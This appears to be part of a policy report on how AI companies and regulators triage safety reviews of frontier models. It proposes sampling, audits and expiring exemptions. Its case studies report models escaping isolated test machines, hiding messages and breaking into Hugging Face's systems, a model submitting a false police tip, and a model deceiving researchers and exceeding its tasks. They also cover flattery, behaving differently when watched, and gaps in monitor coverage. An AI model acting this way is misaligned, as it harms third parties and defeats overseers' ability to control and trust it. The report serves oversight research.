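| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Company staff, with the Responsible Scaling Officer interpreting the policy | Board; Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Safety Advisory Group in doubtful cases | Chief executive or a delegate; board |
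| Google, experimental releases in early 2025 | Google | No outside body |
| EU code | Developer | AI Office, after it receives the report |
| US framework | Developer, by choosing whether to take part | Commerce Department, through export controls |

An AI company has much more to gain from a light review than a researcher who decides whether her own study is exempt. It also has more to lose from a wrong decision, and its staff know the model better than anyone else. It therefore makes sense for the company to decide first which review the model gets, and for someone with less to gain to be able to see and change that decision.

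OpenAI's arrangements fall some way short of this. Its leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and makes all final decisions, though the board can reverse them. Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The company brings in outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available, so a model in the light lane will usually not be tested by outsiders.

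Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Under version 2.2, they had to share a decision to release with the board and the trust before going ahead. Now they share it promptly after approving a risk report, unless the argument depends heavily on marginal risk. Anthropic has added other checks: at least 200 employees see the full report, staff can report violations anonymously, and about once a year a third party examines whether the company followed its own procedures. An outside review of the substance is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

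These checks apply mostly to the risk reports, and much less to the decision that a model doesn't need a separate analysis. An outside reviewer can dispute a report she receives, but she can't ask why nobody analysed a minor release unless she knows about it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports for their transparency but finds that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it favours honesty about what a company can do over promises the company would not keep.

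Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and to put embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, inside AI companies. Anthropic has already begun working with some evaluators of this kind. Unlike readers of published reports, an embedded evaluator could see the updates that staff had decided not to test further, and could examine a few at random. She might not be able to send one to full review against the company's wishes, because the developers' own policies give no outsider that power.

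## What light review of AI models has missed

In the worked example of 1,000 submissions, triage caused every miss, because full review caught every hazard it received. Real reviews are less reliable, so a problem that gets past a light review might have got past a full one too. Triage is to blame only if the company classed the case as less risky and therefore skipped a check that would have found the problem.

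AI developers have disclosed enough about a few episodes since 2025 to attempt this test. The companies chose what to disclose, so the episodes can't show how often light review fails.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The company counted five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year. It expected this one to be fairly subtle and did not announce it. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

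OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Automated tests covered areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests mostly checked whether a malicious user could do direct harm. Experienced staff talked to the model, and a small group of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions. OpenAI reserves two further checks for models that may be at the frontier: tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and red teaming, in which people attack the model to find its faults.

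The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and the hands-on testers did not identify flattery as a problem. OpenAI had people researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but it did not require models to pass a test for flattery before release. The company weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update.

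The A/B test was badly suited to detecting the model's flattery. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this new signal probably made the flattery worse. A test that also counts thumbs-up would tend to score flattery as an improvement, because users might well give a thumbs-up when the model praises their rash plans.

OpenAI also suspects that several changes caused the problem in combination. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI tested the combined changes but did not test for flattery.

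OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. The response was fast, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed many people to the faulty version.

Sorting the release into the lighter review was probably not the main cause. Full review would have added tests for hacking and biological weapons, which have nothing to do with flattery. Red teaming might have helped, since one of its aims is to find new risks, but OpenAI could have overruled red teamers who had only a bad feeling to report, as it did the expert testers. It used even its tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to block releases. The company's review of behaviour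 was weak for large and small releases alike.

OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the metrics are good. It also concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", which, taken literally, would rule out light review. The new test for flattery is practical to run on every update, however, so OpenAI can check for flattery without giving every update a full review.

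### The break-in during OpenAI's internal tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test. A research prototype comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was mainly responsible, and Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had rated Sol's hacking ability High, one level below Critical, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. A week later it added that it had never intended to release the prototype.

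OpenAI had automated monitors to read a model's written reasoning and actions and alert staff to misconduct. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated these monitors on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, "which we considered the highest-risk workloads". They did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the monitors were not running on these hacking tests.

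The tests ran among the workloads with less monitoring, and OpenAI says it decided where to put its monitors by ranking workloads by risk. Neither account mentions anyone examining these particular tests and judging them safe. They may have gone unmonitored because nobody ranked them at all.

Reducing the models' safeguards was defensible, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. Leaving out the monitors is harder to defend, because a monitor that doesn't intervene doesn't lower a model's score, and models encouraged to hack with reduced safeguards seem like obvious ones to monitor.

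| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, a model leaves a first unauthorised message for others |
| May 26 | A model gets onto the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some of the internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, and later rebuilds the affected service |
| July 8 | Models regain access to the internet |
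| July 11 | Models break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert prompts an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion |

OpenAI's alert came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access and eight days after the break-in. By then Hugging Face had detected the break-in and made it public.

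OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is good evidence that sorting was a cause, because the company had a better check and was using it elsewhere. But the estimate is for the monitors as of late August, after OpenAI had used hindsight from the investigation to make them better at recognising this kind of conduct, so the July version might have been slower.

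An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, so more monitoring would not have been enough by itself. The team that noticed the behaviour in late May did not tell the leaders who handled the July 5 investigation. Those leaders fixed the damaged service without realising that models had been using it to communicate, and the hacking tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made these early signs its headline.

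Full review missed one part of the problem. OpenAI had tested and approved the isolated computers, but the models escaped through flaws nobody knew about.

Even a thorough review might have missed the danger if it had tested the prototype as a product. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking tests with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the rate at which the models attacked the surrounding systems sometimes fell more than a hundredfold. Suppose a model attacks in one run in 20 under bare test conditions and one in 2,000 with the usual set-up. Testers who ran the product version 500 times would have about a 78% chance of seeing no attack.

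The danger was also concentrated in a minority of the tasks. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the models discussed in their unauthorised messages. The models that caused most of the trouble had also spent enormous effort on these unsolved tasks. A very long attempt at a task that may be impossible would therefore be a good reason for closer monitoring. OpenAI learned this from the incident, much as the drafters of the exempt categories learned from earlier harms.

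OpenAI then paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety. When a model at Sol's level or above can use tools, OpenAI now requires monitoring of every evaluation and every run of that training stage. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the run.

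OpenAI's approach is still triage, though more cases qualify for full review. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, who said that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see". Reserving full review for more capable models saves computation, but less capable models can still cause some kinds of trouble.

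### A false tip from a small model

Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small, fast models and was about nine months old in July 2026. It had undergone safety review, and the system card Anthropic published at its release covered its behavior when working alone, its tendency to cheat on tests and its potential to help people make weapons.

On July 18, Anthropic had its Claude model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for public tips. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and submitted the form, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports.

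According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it not to fill in forms. The rules covered theft, damage and loss of privacy, but Anthropic apparently had not considered that the model might type a lie into a public website.

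The only check known to have worked was on the police website, which marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Nothing published so far shows that Anthropic watched this model less closely because it was small and old. The company's response suggests a more general gap in monitoring. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, whatever the model, until it could confirm that it would "reliably catch behaviors like these". The same disclosure described Claude models exploiting flaws in outside servers and getting round restrictions to reach data that websites charge for.

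Anthropic attributes most of these incidents to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction when it should stop. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, because no restriction was blocking the model.

More tests of Haiku's abilities would hardly have helped, since any chatbot can write three false sentences. The system card's tests of its conduct were more likely to reveal the problem, but they would have had to include a similar situation. OpenAI's new rule covers only models at or above Sol's level of ability, so it would probably leave a model like Haiku unmonitored. The danger came mostly from the assignment, which let a model make up its own tasks on the live internet. Someone who read the instructions beforehand and asked what the model might do with a form could have prevented the incident in a few minutes.

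### Anthropic's estimate of its own speed

Some triggers for closer review depend on a company's judgement of itself. Anthropic's policy has one for AI that speeds up AI research, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is crossed when Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the reason. Crossing it can make an outside review compulsory.

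In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic placed itself just short of that line, writing that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". It had also written a private version, which it let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version left out that statement. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

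In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thinks the models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic's August report therefore understated how close the company was to that threshold, though METR did not find that the report had hidden a grave danger.

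The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR estimated a factor of about two for progress since October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the August figure was equally uncertain, the chance that the true value was already above 2 was just under half. Anthropic would have put the chance lower, since it suspected its estimate was too high. Even so, "not yet" was much too definite. A company also has an obvious interest in which side of such a line it falls on.

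The error was in how Anthropic described the measurement that decides the lane, though no model had been sent to the wrong one. Closer outside review found the error within about 12 weeks, which someone with only the public report could not have done. It was not the first such correction. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report and expected the company to revise the public text.

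Outsiders can't fully check METR's work, however. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern if the evidence describes research methods. But the redactions also mean that the public has to rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is still an improvement because METR has less to gain from the answer.

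Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The rule counts expectations as well as observations, so the date of crossing depends partly on the company's own judgment about when it expects to cross.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

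OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was numbered like a minor update, but it was meant to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In internal tests, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond the tasks it had been given. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

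OpenAI had not treated GPT-6.1 Astra as minor. In August it had placed Astra models under its strictest security requirements, and it had begun to demand stronger evidence of good conduct throughout training. A lighter rule might well have allowed the model to skip a new assessment. A calendar rule like Anthropic's old six-month limit would not have required one, because the model was due only weeks after its predecessor. A rule based on effective compute would have required one only if the improvement was large enough, and a model can become more deceptive without becoming much more capable.

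The decision is almost the reverse of the one OpenAI made about GPT-4o, when it overruled testers who disliked how the model behaved. Its promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release may explain the difference. But so might any of three other factors: the evidence was stronger this time, a model that works unsupervised can do more damage than one that flatters users, and the company had spent the summer explaining a break-in.

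Nobody can check whether OpenAI was too cautious, because customers never used the model. Tabarrok made the same complaint about drugs that the FDA refuses. But OpenAI had recently seen the danger of a model going beyond its task, when its prototype did so in July and harmed another company's systems.

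## How reviews of frontier models could be triaged

Most of the evidence on expedited lanes comes from medicine. Its lessons about people, such as the temptation to classify one's own case as needing only light review, apply fairly well to AI. Its lessons about products apply less well, because an AI model changes faster than a drug, may behave differently when tested, and can be much easier or much harder to withdraw.

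### How far the medical record transfers

Drug regulators can spend years checking a product because the product stays the same. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or people use it in new ways. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent for changes to a model. A follow-up study that took as long as a confirmatory drug trial would be little use, because the developer would have replaced the model several times before the study finished.

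An AI model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when a regulator is watching. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, that kept the tasks the same and varied who the model was told it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but when models were told they were talking to employees of AI labs, their answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

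The standard remedy for verification bias is to give some of the cleared cases the definitive test. This remedy is weaker when a model can tell that it is being tested. If the model behaves well in both the quick test and the full review for that reason, the full review will confirm the mistaken clearance.

A developer can switch off a hosted model, one that runs only on the developer's own computers, within hours. The developer can also monitor what the model does, whereas a drug company can't monitor every dose. Light review is therefore easier to defend for a hosted model, as long as someone is monitoring it and switching it off would stop the harm. Switching it off would not stop a user who has already learned from it how to make a pathogen.

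A sensible rule would require full review before a developer publishes a model's weights, even if the model had been running safely on the developer's own computers, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

### When nobody is sure whether a model is new

Whoever triages a model has to choose a lane even when they can't tell whether it has a new kind of ability. Company rules mostly favour light review in such cases, because full review starts only when tests or staff detect a notable improvement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's rule of this kind, arguing that by the time anyone notices a jump in ability, it may be too large for the existing safeguards. It recommends frequent evaluations on a fixed schedule, which don't depend on anyone noticing a jump first.

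Full review could instead be the default unless someone grants an exemption. Brundage and colleagues mention a version in which technically knowledgeable regulators could grant exemptions quickly. The developer would have to explain why its model was ordinary, so an unusual model could no longer skip full review just because no question on a form covered its unusual features.

In the worked example of 1,000 submissions, six of the ten unmentioned hazards entered the expedited lane. Suppose that sorters must now send anything doubtful to full review, and that they have doubts about half of those six and about a tenth of the 595 or so harmless cases in the lane. Total misses would fall from 10 to 7, and reviewers would have about 63 more cases to examine, or 21 for each extra hazard they catch. That much extra review would be worthwhile for models that might help someone build a weapon, but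 not for questionnaires.

The rule doesn't catch hazards that look routine. It also depends on sorters admitting when they are unsure, which is harder a week before a launch.

### Triggers beyond test scores

A rule that triggers a review when a model gets new tools, wider access or longer unsupervised work is more likely than a benchmark to catch a case like Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the police. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar. Each certificate would specify the model version, the safety settings and how people access the model, and a material change to any of these or a serious incident would prompt a new review.

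Lawmakers have mostly used training computation to decide which models to cover. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also proposes a computation threshold, above which outsiders would have to test each model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's accompanying proposal calls for the criteria to be reviewed at least once a year and for measures of capability to eventually replace computation.

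Brundage and colleagues warn that the amount of computation used in a model's initial training has become a worse guide to its ability, partly because developers can now improve results by letting the model compute for longer before it replies. A model trained on biological data might also be dangerous in that field while doing badly on general tests. They suggest setting several thresholds and requiring an audit when a model crosses any of them.

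The US government's voluntary framework has a narrower trigger. Under Executive Order 14409, a model is covered if it shows enough hacking ability on a classified test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A model that was unusually good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

Developers add tools all the time, so if every new connection to a calendar or a spreadsheet triggered full review, hardly anything would be left in the light lane. A developer could limit the triggers to large changes, such as a model's first unrestricted access to the internet or its first chance to spend money. But that list would have the same weakness as the exempt categories, since the next dangerous change might not be on it. The list would work best alongside the rule that doubtful cases get full review.

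### Who should do the sorting

A team that has to release a model next week shouldn't decide how much review the model needs. The easiest remedy is to give the decision to other employees whose pay and promotion don't depend on the release. They would know the product and could decide quickly, but as employees they wouldn't be fully independent of the company.

Governments can also concentrate too much authority in one place. The June executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency set the standard for hacking ability and then decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which take no money from AI developers, assess the models and that government agencies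 still make the final decision. The paper says this extra step would take time and resources, but that the centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

States are relying on private auditors. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. Developers must also publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous models, so an auditor could presumably discover that a company had ignored its own thresholds. But an annual audit might not discover this until months after the model's release.

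California has started by regulating AI auditors. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", but does not require any developer to hire one. A companion law sets up a register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

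Federal commitments are moving faster but are weaker. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports it.

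SB 813 allows developers to pay auditors market rates but, to discourage lenient audits, forbids any payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues think such a ban is not enough, because an auditor may still hope to be hired again. They list alternatives, including payment by insurers or from an industry levy, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. Anthropic's proposal would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, to prevent "evaluator shopping". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a new body to accredit and fund evaluators.

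The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants might grow too friendly with a company's staff. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Moving evaluators between companies would reduce that danger, but they would have less time to learn how each company works.

### Exemptions that expire

An exemption that lasts for the life of a project makes sense only if the project stays harmless. Brundage and colleagues would have an AI certificate expire after a fixed period or become invalid when something important changes. Similarly, an aviation company that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply to amend its approval.

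Expiring approvals suit AI better than drugs in one respect. A drug's confirmatory trial can run late for good reasons, but an AI developer can retest a hosted model at any time, so it would have few good excuses for missing the deadline.

Renewals could take up a lot of time, however. Suppose a developer puts 30 releases a year through light review and keeps each in service for 12 months. Six-month exemptions would require 30 renewals a year, and three-month exemptions would require 90. Twelve-month exemptions would require none, but then there would be no renewal reviews to catch problems while a model is in service. Six months, with earlier expiry if the model gets important new tools or access, seems a reasonable place to start.

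Triage also needs a rule for what happens when a model's exemption runs out. Sexton proposes releasing models in stages, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first. A hosted model whose exemption had lapsed could go back to that first stage until someone reviewed it. This wouldn't work for published weights, because people could keep running the copies they had downloaded.

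### A public count of each lane

The FDA's lists of approvals let outsiders see how its expedited programmes have grown. No comparable series seems to exist for AI models. Developers could publish quarterly counts of the releases, updates and large internal deployments that went into each lane, and of those that moved from light to full review. This would take little effort and reveal few secrets. The figures would fit naturally in the public tracker that Brundage and colleagues suggest, which would list each company's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions.

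Readers would need to know the sorting rules to interpret the number of light reviews, and companies don't always announce when those rules change. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks, gives Anthropic's fourfold trigger as an example. When Anthropic replaced it, the accompanying post described the new schedule of risk reports but didn't mention that the old trigger was gone. A sudden rise in the number of light reviews would at least have prompted someone to ask whether the rules had changed.

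For the White House framework, Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep the detailed hacking tests classified but publish a simple screening threshold based on computation or capability. Export controls on hardware already use public measures such as processor speed. Some developers would still try to keep their models just below the threshold, so officials would have to adjust it from time to time.

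A developer could also easily distort a count by combining ten updates into one release or describing a new model as an update. Someone else should therefore define what counts as a case.

### What a random sample can show

In medicine, the most persistent problem with expedited review has been that nobody rechecks the cases that passed. Rechecking a random sample of them addresses this, but sampling is much less powerful for AI because there are so few releases.

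Suppose a share *r* of cases in the lane is hazardous. The chance that *n* random cases are all clean is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that a clean sample fails to exclude with 95 percent confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. If full review catches only half of the hazards it examines, the limit doubles, as shown in the last column of the table.

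| Clean cases in a row | Time needed at 30 a year | Upper limit, perfect review | Upper limit, review that catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 year | 9.5% | 19% |
| 60 | 2 years | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 300 | 10 years | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 2,995 | about 100 years | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A review body with thousands of cases could fully review 300 of them, find no hazards, and conclude that the true rate of hazards was below about 1 percent. A developer with 30 light-lane releases a year could review every one, find no hazards, and rule out only rates above about 10 percent. If full review is reliable, the developer would know that those 30 releases were clean, but not whether its sorting rule would work as well on next year's releases. Even if the rule let through one hazard in every 20 cases, there would be about a one in five chance of finding none in 30 releases.

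Reviewing all 30 would also defeat the purpose of having a light lane. If auditors picked six at random and three of the 30 were hazardous, they would miss all three about half the time.

The calculation assumes the cases are independent. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same formula for a different kind of audit, warns that documents may not be independent if they share an author or have related prompts. AI releases are often related too. If a developer's 30 releases come from only three base models, and every release inherits any hazard in its base model, the sample contains about three independent cases. Three clean cases rule out only rates above 63 percent.

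Ten developers with 30 releases each per year could pool their results to reach 300. But a pooled hazard rate of 1 percent could mean that nine developers had no hazards and the tenth had them in 10 percent of its releases.

Running more tests on each model gives a tighter limit on its rate of harmful answers, but does not measure how often the developer puts a dangerous model in the light lane. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, its true rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.57 percent. With 2,100 prompts, the largest set the paper reviewed, the limit falls to 0.14 percent, which would still allow about 1,400 harmful answers to a million similar prompts.

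Sampling alone therefore can't prove that an AI lane is safe, but it can reveal that hazardous releases are getting through. If a tenth of releases were hazardous, six full reviews would find at least one nearly half the time, and 30 would do so 96 percent of the time. Finding even one would be a good reason to recheck the quick tests that had passed it. Sorters might also be more careful if an outside reviewer could check any of their decisions.

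Developers of hosted models can also sample conversations, which far outnumber releases. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random sampling doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Sampling thousands of conversations could measure a familiar harm quite precisely, but would help little with a harm that reviewers didn't recognise or that had never occurred.

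### Cost, scarce evaluators and large companies

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that their most basic outside audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level $1 million or more. At the basic level, auditing six sampled releases a year would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million, and auditing all 30 would cost $9 million to $18 million. The largest developers could easily pay that, but $18 million is more than the annual budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

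A basic audit is also a weak version of full review, because it relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors and can't detect abilities that require sophisticated elicitation. A sample reviewed this way might miss the same hazards as the quick tests, so a developer would probably do better to pay for two thorough reviews than for six basic ones.

More funding can't immediately increase the number of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR has about 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has about 15 to 20. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. This shortage is a reason to triage reviews, because if governments order more audits than these people can do well, auditors may do them poorly.

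Taylor (2026), who established CAISI and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI is improving faster than people's capacity to check it. He calls for public, standardised testing tools. Shared, automated tools could let a small group of evaluators test more models for known dangers, but people would still have to look for unfamiliar ones.

Legislators could also write the wrong rules into law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's frontier AI law into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report favours laws that make companies disclose evidence and let governments verify it. Public counts and small random samples fit that approach because both would show whether stricter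 sorting rules were needed.

Finally, compulsory review may protect the companies that can most easily afford it. Brundage and colleagues concede that some startups might abandon a product because they lack the capacity for even a basic audit. Secret rules add to the disadvantage for small companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed its framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations have asked the government to publish the framework.

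Illinois limits the burden by requiring audits only of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and by dividing the state's administrative costs among them. But a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. An industry levy could pay for audits of small developers whose models seemed dangerous, which would answer most of the objection about cost. It wouldn't shorten the queue for evaluators, and waiting hurts a startup with one product much more than a company with twenty.
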